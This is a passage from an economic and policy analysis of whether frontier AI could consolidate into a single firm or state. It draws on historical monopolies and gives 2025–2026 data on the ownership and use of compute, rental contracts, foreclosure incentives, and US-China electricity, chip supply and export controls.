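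Alcoa's power was still limited. Its profits averaged only about 10 per cent of the capital invested, and the court found it hard to avoid concluding that the threat of imports kept its prices down. Alcoa was the only American producer and a tariff protected it, but there were several large producers abroad. An American AI developer that defeated all its domestic rivals would be in a similar position as long as customers could use Chinese open-weight models.

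The Second World War ended Alcoa's monopoly. Reynolds Metals opened its first smelter in 1941 with a government loan. The government also built plants, with about twice the smelting capacity that Alcoa had in 1947. According to *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (S.D.N.Y. 1950), the New York trial court's opinion on the remedy, the government sold or leased plants to prospective competitors after the war on terms that did not necessarily reflect what the plants had cost, because it cared more about creating competition than about recovering its money. Reynolds and a new company, Kaiser, took over enough of the plants to become integrated producers.

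In the Pacific Northwest, the new plants ran on electricity from federal dams on the Columbia River. Alcoa's competitors could buy this public power, so Alcoa could no longer keep them out by signing contracts with private power companies. By 1950 it had only about half of the country's smelting capacity.

In this case, one firm used energy contracts to shut out competitors, but it also had patents and import agreements, and its monopoly outlasted the contracts by decades. For AI, the tactic to watch for would be a developer paying a utility to refuse power to other developers. Ordinary large purchases are less worrying, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost and developers can choose among many regions.

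### Chip factories

As the number of leading chip foundries fell from 26 to three, the cost of a leading-edge factory rose from around $1 billion in the mid-1990s to around $20 billion today. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* adds that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the smallest circuits, at up to $200 million each.

Chip manufacturers have to pay for new equipment and research with each generation. Experience also matters a great deal, because the share of chips that work rises as engineers find and remove the causes of defects. A manufacturer with more orders learns faster, so its costs fall and it attracts still more orders. GlobalFoundries, one of the largest foundries, gave up on the 7-nanometre generation in 2018 because it did not expect enough customers to justify the expense.

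TSMC is now far ahead of Samsung and Intel in chip manufacturing. Intel led until the mid-2010s, when it was much larger than TSMC. It lost the lead after long delays in its 10-nanometre process, which shows that scale did not protect it from engineering mistakes. TSMC's business model also helped it. TSMC makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own, so Apple and Nvidia can hand over their designs without helping a competitor.

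Governments have influenced chip manufacturing mainly by funding it. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's initial capital in 1987, and the American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage manufacturers to build factories in the United States. Without such subsidies, fewer firms might be near the frontier, but TSMC might not exist either.

### What went with a single supplier

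In most of these industries, having only one supplier to choose from was a local condition.

| | Suppliers open to a typical customer | Suppliers in the wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Freight railways around 2001 | One or two | Eight large ones in the United States |
| Electricity wires | One | About 3,000 in the United States |
| Electricity generation since the 1990s | Many, through the grid | Many |
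| Local telephones, 1920s to 1984 | One | AT&T with four fifths, and many independents |
| New aluminium, 1912 to 1940 | Alcoa or imports | One in the United States, several abroad |
| Leading-edge chips today | One to three | One to three worldwide |

The three classic utilities had local monopolies because their equipment could serve only one place. Wires in Boston could not deliver power to a house in Chicago, and a second network in the same city meant duplicating nearly everything. Exclusive franchises then protected the company that survived, and the technology changed slowly enough for a network to last for decades. Customers had several suppliers where the product could travel, as electricity from competing generators could once utilities had to share their lines. They also had several where a new technology, such as the truck or microwave radio, bypassed the old network.

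Aluminium and chips are different because buyers can ship them anywhere, so no local boundary stops the largest producer from growing. These two industries came closest to having a single supplier for a whole market. In both, experience and steady expansion helped the leader as much as the cost of any one plant did. Alcoa also had about 20 years of patent protection before it faced any competition at home. AT&T, the other company that dominated an entire country, also started with patent protection.

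### How AI compares

AI models are even easier to supply over long distances than aluminium. A data centre in Texas can answer a question from Paris in a fraction of a second, without the developer building anything in France. Distance therefore doesn't limit a leading developer's market, but its competitors can also reach every customer from the day they start selling. Unlike a household, which has to move house to change its electricity company, a business can often switch AI models by changing some software.

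Like aluminium and chips, and unlike the services of local utilities, AI can be sold worldwide. A natural monopoly in AI would therefore be worldwide unless governments kept foreign models out, which is bad news for people who hope that AI will remain dispersed. This also makes the usual comparison with electricity misleading. AI developers use a lot of electricity, but they don't own anything like the wire to a customer's house.

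AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much faster. Suppose an incumbent's chips last five years and it replaces a fifth of them each year. A newcomer that buys the same number of chips each year will have an equal fleet after five years. With railway track that lasts 50 years, catching up this way would take 50 years. Rapid growth makes the incumbent's past investment matter even less. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of its year-end capacity was less than a year old.

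Short-lived equipment should also make price wars shorter. The West Shore's track could still be used to undercut the New York Central decades after its first owner failed. A bankrupt AI developer's chips might be used to compete for a few more years, but its model would soon be out of date. For the same reason, a struggling developer can't keep operating with old equipment as a railway could.

Goldstein and Salib think rapid technical change will prevent a monopoly. They cite trucks and wireless telephones as evidence that later innovations often undermine a natural monopoly, and AI is changing faster than railways did. But chip technology also changed quickly, and this drove firms out because each generation required another round of spending. Whether followers can copy the leader cheaply matters more than the pace of change. Much of TSMC's knowledge is in the routines of its engineers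 and the settings of its machines, which competitors cannot see. AI developers have been worse at keeping secrets, although AI would become more like chip manufacturing if they stopped releasing their best models.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj draw a gloomier lesson from history than Goldstein and Salib do. They agree that secrecy and patents are unlikely to keep competitors out of AI for long. But they point out that a few firms often dominated typesetting, aerospace, personal computers and disk drives, even though costs fell and knowledge of the technology spread widely. The firms that profited controlled other things newcomers needed. In AI, these include computing capacity and private data. Azoulay and colleagues expect the companies that own them to confine newcomers to building applications, much as Apple and Google did with smartphones.

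Azoulay and colleagues wrote their argument early in 2024, and Anthropic's rise since then only partly fits it. Anthropic reached the frontier without owning most of its compute, but it relied on money and chips from Amazon and Google. Azoulay and colleagues predict an oligopoly. Several large technology companies own the assets they consider decisive, so the history they cite supports expecting a few firms and gives no particular reason to expect only one.

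Even where technical change did end a monopoly, it took a long time. Railways faced serious competition from trucks only after about 70 years, and Alcoa remained the sole American aluminum producer for 32 years after its last important patent expired. Goldstein and Salib are mostly concerned with how much customers overpay before competition arrives. But even a few years of monopoly could lead to a unipolar outcome if the monopolist can use them to make its position permanent.

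No AI developer has the legal protection that electricity and telephone companies received, but that could change. If a government licensed only one developer for safety or security reasons, it would be granting something close to a franchise, and that developer would be the single survivor because of the law.

### Regulating AI like a utility

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman propose applying to AI the legal tools that governments developed for these older industries. They think regulators should act before AI companies gain enough political influence to block or weaken the rules. Open-weight models do not reassure them, because anyone who runs one still depends on a few chipmakers and cloud companies.

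Some of Narechania and Sitaraman's proposals would leave a market with few suppliers but aim to prevent abuse. Regulators could control prices and the quality of service, or require a cloud company to treat all customers alike. They could also forbid it to own businesses that compete with its customers, a rule known as structural separation. Other proposals would add suppliers or change who owns them. These include a public option, which is a service the government provides alongside private ones, such as a publicly owned computing centre, and cooperatives, in which users own the business.

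They doubt that antitrust lawsuits would be enough, and Alcoa's case supports that doubt. The government sued in 1937, and the trial court was still deciding on a remedy in 1950, thirteen years later, which is longer than large language models have existed. The Second Circuit also left a possible defence for firms that become monopolists without trying to. One of its examples was a market so small that only a plant large enough to supply all of it could cover its costs. If frontier AI were a natural monopoly, the surviving firm might be able to use that defence, and the main alternative to lawsuits would be rules written in advance.

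Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to controls on price and quality. These controls let one firm dominate, which avoids duplicate spending, but they require regulators to decide what the firm should provide. Goldstein and Salib think this would be disastrous in AI, where even leading researchers disagree about which methods will work. In their view, the only way to find out is to let many companies make expensive bets, most of which will fail. They cite work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which they take to show that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to need new ideas and have enough market power to profit from them. They suggest that the best response to a natural monopoly in AI might be "nothing, at least for now".

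Regulation has sometimes protected established companies from new competition. Regulators and AT&T kept other companies' equipment off the telephone network until 1968, and Congress extended price regulation from railways to trucks in 1935, when trucks were the new competitor. Price control would also be hard in AI, because the price of a given quality of service falls at least fivefold in a year, and a commission could take that long to set a fair price. But regulation does not always stop invention. AT&T's laboratories produced the transistor in 1947, while regulators controlled the company's telephone prices.

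Goldstein and Salib are less hostile to public options but doubt they would achieve much. Private investors already put huge sums into AI, and a state-run developer would have to compete for the same scarce engineers. Public money may be better spent as it was in aluminium, where the government financed plants and passed them to private companies that wanted to enter the industry. Within a few years, Alcoa had two domestic competitors. A government could do something similar in AI by leasing computing capacity to smaller developers at low prices. The precedent is imperfect because the government had built its smelters for the war and had little use for them afterwards, whereas AI chips are in great demand.

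Azoulay and colleagues also favour dividing up the scarce assets or forcing their owners to share them, but expect strong political opposition. They also hope that one technology giant will give its models away to weaken the others. They had Meta in mind, but Meta has since wavered about publishing its models.

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which businesses the rules would cover. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to companies that sell AI models, and say they are agnostic about chips and cloud computing. Their objection to regulating the price of a model therefore doesn't count against a rule that stops Google or Microsoft from favouring its own AI division when it rents out chips. Railways give a rough idea of what structural separation might cost. Ivaldi and McCullough estimated that putting track and trains in separate companies would raise costs by about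 2 per cent, or by 36 per cent if the trains were also divided among three specialised operators. The figures would be different for data centres, but separate ownership is evidently workable there, since OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their compute.

The choice of rules also affects whether the outcome is unipolar. Price regulation would protect customers but leave the most capable systems with a single AI developer under government supervision. Equal access to data centres would help competing developers stay in business.

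## Who holds AI compute now

Most independent AI developers rent their compute, so who holds it depends on whether we count the owners of AI chips or the developers that use them. Both counts are relevant to premise 4, that advantages of scale leave one firm ahead rather than a few.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google owns the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its compute comes from its own TPUs. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

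Much of this compute never reaches the owners' own AI researchers. Hyperscalers also rent chips to customers and use them for products such as advertising systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) works out how much of Google's compute went to Google DeepMind:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.
2. About 69 per cent of these were running, or 3.42 million. The rest were waiting for installation.
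3. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took up 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other half.
4. DeepMind therefore used about 46 per cent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

The guesses in step 3 are rough, and DeepMind's share could be between a third and two thirds. But by this calculation, Google's lead in ownership could have given DeepMind at most about twice as much compute as OpenAI, even if Google had dropped every cloud customer, switched off its advertising systems and given DeepMind every running chip. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling training compute lowers a model's loss by only about 3 per cent. That could still matter on long tasks, but it is a small improvement to set against giving up most of Google's business.

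### Who uses them

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference. The last two columns give each developer's share of the five-firm total and the square of that share.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 809 |
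| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 101 |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same result. The figure for Anthropic depends on an estimate in a leaked memo to investors from OpenAI, its main competitor.

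The squared percentage shares add up to about 2,200. This sum is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure concentration. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared) and a market with n equal firms scores 10,000/n, so 2,200 is equivalent to about 4.5 equal firms. Even if DeepMind's compute were at the top of its range and everyone else's at the bottom, the score would be about 2,800, equivalent to 3.6 equal firms.

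The American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so even one between the two smallest developers in the table would add about 330. Under the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500, a market made up of these five firms would have been moderately concentrated. Under both sets of guidelines, the agencies start to worry about market power long before a market is close to unipolar.

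The index also overstates concentration because it leaves out everyone except the five developers. Epoch AI thinks that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five developers probably used less than half of them. If the total was 16 million, the squares of their percentage shares add up to about 330. Google owns a quarter of AI compute and the other four hyperscalers own 46 per cent between them, so the comparable score for ownership would be about 1,150 if those four held equal shares, and higher if they didn't. Ownership of AI compute is therefore probably more concentrated than its use.

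Neither 2,200 nor 330 is quite right for frontier AI. Much of the other compute runs advertising systems, smaller language models, and models for biology or robotics, none of which compete with OpenAI. But a developer that wants to catch up can try to rent that compute.

### What has changed in 2026

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI, which spent more than twice as much on cloud computing in 2025. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

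Projections of power capacity are just as close. Some forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast for the end of 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. The newsletter Measured AI projects 9.5 GW for Anthropic that year (cited in Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

The two companies also dominate the market for rented compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730 billion in signed AI compute contracts to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic, with Microsoft third at $71 billion. AIStockWire is an investors' newsletter, and it counts contracts at face value, including upper limits that a buyer may never reach. Its count is also a poor measure of Google's position, because Google owns most of the compute it uses.

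If these figures are roughly right, the frontier is narrowing to Google and two large independent developers. This gives some support to the argument from scale, since the smaller developers are falling behind, but little to premise 4, because the runner-up has been gaining on the leader.

### From a fifth of the world's compute to four fifths

Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of how far this could go. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

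share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch AI rounds the second figure to about 80 per cent and calls the illustration naïve.

The result is sensitive to the assumed starting share and growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies' actual share was 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. Starting from 15 per cent, they would reach 63 per cent after five years. If they started from 20 per cent but grew only 15 per cent faster than the total, they would reach 40 per cent. The assumed growth rates come from one or two years of data.

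After about five and a half years, the formula gives a share above 100 per cent, so the two growth rates can't both last that long. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's stock of chips as long as they can rent chips that others now use. Once they use nearly all of the stock, they can grow only as fast as it does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even allowing for better chips. Spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

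Other owners would probably limit OpenAI and Anthropic before that. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. If they kept that share and used all of it themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic could use at most two thirds of the total. To reach 80 per cent, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rent a good deal of these two competitors' compute.

The illustration also concerns two firms. If each had 40 per cent of the world's compute, the index would be a little above 3,200, equivalent to about three equal firms. To end up alone, one of them would also have to keep outgrowing the other. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You). If those rates continued for five years from 2026 levels, Anthropic would spend more than three times as much as OpenAI, but that would be $41 trillion a year, roughly a third of today's world output.

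### Landlords that are also competitors

SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, trains its own Grok models and also rents data centres to Anthropic and Google. The rentals began in May with Colossus 1, a site in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records an agreement between the two companies that by June covered about 325,000 chips at two sites for $1.25 billion a month. They have since expanded it, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

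SpaceX had several reasons to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor. It had struggled to combine Colossus 1 with its other data centres because of connection delays and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suggests that SpaceX also wanted revenue before selling shares to the public, and that it may be good at building data centres during a shortage. By November, renting compute to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Elon Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI.

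Chips are worth most to whoever has the best models to run on them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. A chip owner whose own models sell badly makes more by renting its chips to Anthropic than by competing with it. This kept Anthropic supplied when it was short of chips. But it can also concentrate AI development, because a company that falls behind can profit from renting out its chips instead of trying to catch up.

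The hyperscalers have also invested in the AI companies that rent their compute. The table shows what Anthropic has promised its four largest suppliers. The figures come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, except the updated Google figure, which comes from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Who can end it early | Supplier's recent financing of Anthropic |
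|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Anthropic, after a serious breach by Google | $10 billion, and up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | Anthropic, after a serious breach by Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Anthropic, after a serious breach by Microsoft; undelivered parts separately | Shareholder, size undisclosed |
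| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | None reported |

These investments don't give the hyperscalers control of Anthropic. The preferred shares that Google and Amazon bought carry no votes, and their agreements with Anthropic limit Google to 14.99 per cent of the company and Amazon to 12 per cent, though each investor can waive its own limit. But the investments give Google a reason to compete less fiercely with Anthropic. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google loses a sale but receives rent for the chips that serve the customer, and its Anthropic shares gain slightly in value. The concentration index counts Google and Anthropic as fully independent, so it somewhat understates how closely their interests align.

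### Whether an owner could cut off a tenant

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm that controls something its competitors need withholds it or supplies a worse version. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, worry about this because the same companies operate at several levels of the AI industry. They argue that in a competitive market, each level would have several rivals and no company would operate at more than one level. They add that keeping a market open is much easier than reopening it.

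Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models when foreclosure pays. A company sells access to its AI model to app developers and also has an app of its own. It gives its competitors worse service than it gives itself if

α · m · s₀ · [(1 − s₀) + s] > p · ρ · η / q.

The left side is what the company gains by drawing customers to its own app. It depends on how much an app's quality relies on the model (α), the profit per customer (m), and the market shares of the company's own app (s₀) and each competing app (s). The right side is the revenue the company loses when competitors leave. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a competitor stays in the market (ρ), the quality of service that competitor gets (q), and how strongly ρ responds to q (η).

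As an arbitrary example, let α = 0.5, m = 1, s₀ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, so the left side is 0.135. If p = 0.2 and ρ = q = 0.8, the right side is 0.2η. Giving competitors worse service is then profitable if η is below 0.675, meaning that a 10 per cent cut in quality drives away fewer than about 7 per cent of them. If competitors can leave more easily than that, giving them worse service loses money.

Besanson's model has only one supplier, so it probably exaggerates the danger where there are several. It concerns access to models, but an owner of data centres faces a similar choice between renting out its chips and keeping them for itself. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $17 billion a year over seven years. To profit from taking those chips back, Google would have to earn more than that from them another way. That sum is about a quarter of Anthropic's annualised revenue in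 August, and OpenAI would be competing for the same customers. But if Gemini sold as well as Claude, the chips could bring in about twice their rent, and Google would have good reason to keep them when the contract ended.

According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders.

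SpaceX is the more immediate risk. An unnamed customer paid it about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer was Anthropic. If so, roughly half of Anthropic's spending on compute that quarter went to a competitor that will soon be able to end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue by ending it, but it told American regulators that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute is scarce. That scarcity would also make it hard for Anthropic to replace the lost compute.

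Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence. It rents from more than a dozen companies and has built software that spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also begun to lease sites for its own data centres, at a cost of about $125 billion over five years. No single provider could quickly put it out of business, although losing SpaceX could set it back by months. If a provider cut off a developer, the chips would go to whoever rented them next, so such cutoffs would produce a single leader only if the same developer kept getting the chips.

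### Chips and memory

The industry is more concentrated further up the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two thirds of the world total. TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's advanced AI chips, as well as those that Google, Amazon and AMD design. Nvidia or TSMC could do more damage to a frontier developer than a company that rents it compute could. But neither is a leading AI developer, so neither would gain customers by cutting off a developer's supply.

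A supplier usually does better with many customers. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and is worth $50,000 to any developer. A single buyer can hold the price somewhere in between, perhaps at $30,000, because the supplier has nobody else to sell to. If several developers want more chips than the supplier can make, they bid the price up towards $50,000. A very large buyer can also design its own chips, as Google did. Nvidia therefore has reason to keep smaller developers in business. It has invested in Reflection AI, a startup that builds open-weight models. Reflection will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes this arrangement as putting Nvidia on both sides of the trade.

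A developer that expected to become a monopolist could try to pay suppliers not to serve its competitors. In the Cournot example with $100 billion of spending, four competing developers have $5 billion between them after all their costs. A single developer that charged twice its running costs would have $45 billion, so it could far outbid them for an exclusive contract with a supplier. Alcoa bought this kind of exclusivity in its contracts with hydropower companies.

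An exclusive deal with Nvidia wouldn't shut competitors out, because they could still use chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. TSMC is the only company that could stop nearly all of them by refusing to make their chips. It would have to drop some of its largest customers and then negotiate with the one that remained, and the American and Taiwanese governments would probably intervene. Cutting off competitors this way is possible, but a government seems more likely than a company to do it.

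High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. They sell most of it in advance, under contracts that fix volumes and sometimes require a deposit. They also have to test it with each new chip design. Most of their customers are chip designers such as Nvidia, so an AI developer normally gets its memory as part of a finished chip. In a shortage, the memory goes first to companies that ordered early and could guarantee payment.

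A developer can also approach memory makers directly. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, aiming for 900,000 wafers of memory a month, a large share of world output. Letters of intent do not bind either side, and the makers have the same reason as Nvidia to avoid depending on one buyer. But if such an order became binding before new factories opened, it could hold back every other developer, including those with plenty of money and electricity.

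## How power and chips are divided among states

Countries face the same shortages of electricity and chips as companies. China has plenty of electricity but few advanced chips, while the United States controls the supply of the best chips but has trouble powering them. Premise 4 of the argument from scale, applied to states, is that such advantages leave one country ahead rather than a few.

### What a large grid allows

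Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The table shows what share of a country's average electricity generation 30 GW would take, and what share would go to one 3.3 GW site, the size of the largest planned data centre Epoch AI knew of. The rows for India and the Gulf states use generation totals from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute.

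| | 30 GW of AI data centres | One 3.3 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| United States | 5% | 0.5% |
| India | 14% | 1.5% |
| Japan | 25% | 2.5% |
| Six Gulf states together | 33% | 4% |
| France | 50% | 5% |
| Britain | 90% | 9% |

Only China and the United States could supply 30 GW without much strain, but hosting a single frontier developer takes far less. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, 1.9 GW, would take about 6 per cent of Britain's generation. The 9.5 GW that one newsletter projects for Anthropic in 2027 would take 8 per cent of Japan's, 16 per cent of France's and 29 per cent of Britain's. Countries can also pool their supply. The European Union generates roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, so 30 GW would take about a tenth of it.

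But demand is growing quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres worldwide will use more than 100 GW by 2030. Hosting all of them in one country would take about a fifth of current generation in the United States, or 8 per cent in China. Grid size therefore rules out most countries as hosts for the largest fleets, but leaves at least the United States and China.

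### China's growing power supply

China used 10,368 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 5 per cent more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase equals a steady draw of about 56 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States added only about 50 GW of comparable round-the-clock capacity between 2000 and 2023. Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* reports that China's power industry federation expects consumption to grow another 5 to 6 per cent in 2026. That would add a steady draw of 59 to 71 GW.

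Installed capacity overstates China's advantage. It reached 3,790 GW in November 2025, up 17 per cent in a year (Xinhua's *China's Installed Power Capacity Sees Steady Expansion* (2025)), but much of the growth came from solar panels and wind turbines, which produce far less than their full output on average. China also has 36 nuclear reactors under construction, totalling 38.9 GW, according to the American Nuclear Society's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026). New reactors added only 1.1 GW in 2025 and 2.2 GW in the first five months of 2026.

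China can power any AI chips it is likely to get. American data centres often wait years for a grid connection, but the United States has so far kept its lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, with 14 per cent in China and less than 5 per cent in the European Union.

### The shortage of chips

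Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much computing. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's output would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of the American total, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute.

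American export controls explain much of this gap. They keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading foundry, can print only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC can. But a shortage of high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei more than SMIC's capacity does. In a forecast for 2025 to 2027, SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could print tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Chinese companies cannot yet make enough memory for that many processors.

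Chinese memory production is growing fast, but this may not help Huawei catch up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia if it relied entirely on Chinese memory.

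Chinese developers have more compute than these production figures suggest, because they also buy and rent foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's compute, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 36% |
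| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 0.46 million | 16% |
| Smuggled into China | 0.45 million | 16% |

The figures for rented and smuggled chips come from simulations based on scattered reports. While ChinaTalk was preparing its count, a single news story about smuggling raised the estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent.

Chinese companies also have less money to spend on AI. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while four American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to the researcher Kyle Chan's testimony to the US Congress in April 2026. Even if the United States lifted all its export controls, Chinese companies would probably buy fewer chips than American companies for some time.

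### Export controls in 2026

The United States relaxed its export policy in January, letting Nvidia apply to sell its H200 chip to China, with total sales limited to half of what American customers received, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Few H200s, if any, reached China. In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them there, and Beijing had been withholding approval for about 600,000 to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those 600,000 chips were equivalent in computing power to two thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

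On 16 November the American government also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Overseas data centres that supply a lot of compute to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to obtain an American licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too, unless an American company runs the data centre receiving them.

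The rule could hurt Chinese developers badly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could train large models on chips abroad because of the delay in sending data, but signals cross the Pacific in a fraction of a second. Tencent's president said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' overseas compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

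The shortage may also reduce the number of developers in China. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity and that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres. Startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model, so a policy aimed at China could also weaken the competition that holds down prices in America.

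The size of the US lead in AI compute depends heavily on chip export policy. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's best chip, it would gain less than four times as much. Economies of scale are the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to policy.

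### Making up for weaker chips with more of them

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that China could use four or ten times as many chips, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* recounts. This is possible in principle because many chips can work on one model at once. Huawei already connects 384 chips in a single fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

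Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT show what the substitution costs:

1. The B300 does 13.5 quadrillion operations a second and the 950DT does 2 quadrillion, so it takes about 6.75 Huawei chips to match the arithmetic of one B300.
2. At roughly $20,000 each, those chips cost $135,000. The B300 costs about $40,000, so the same arithmetic costs 3.4 times as much.
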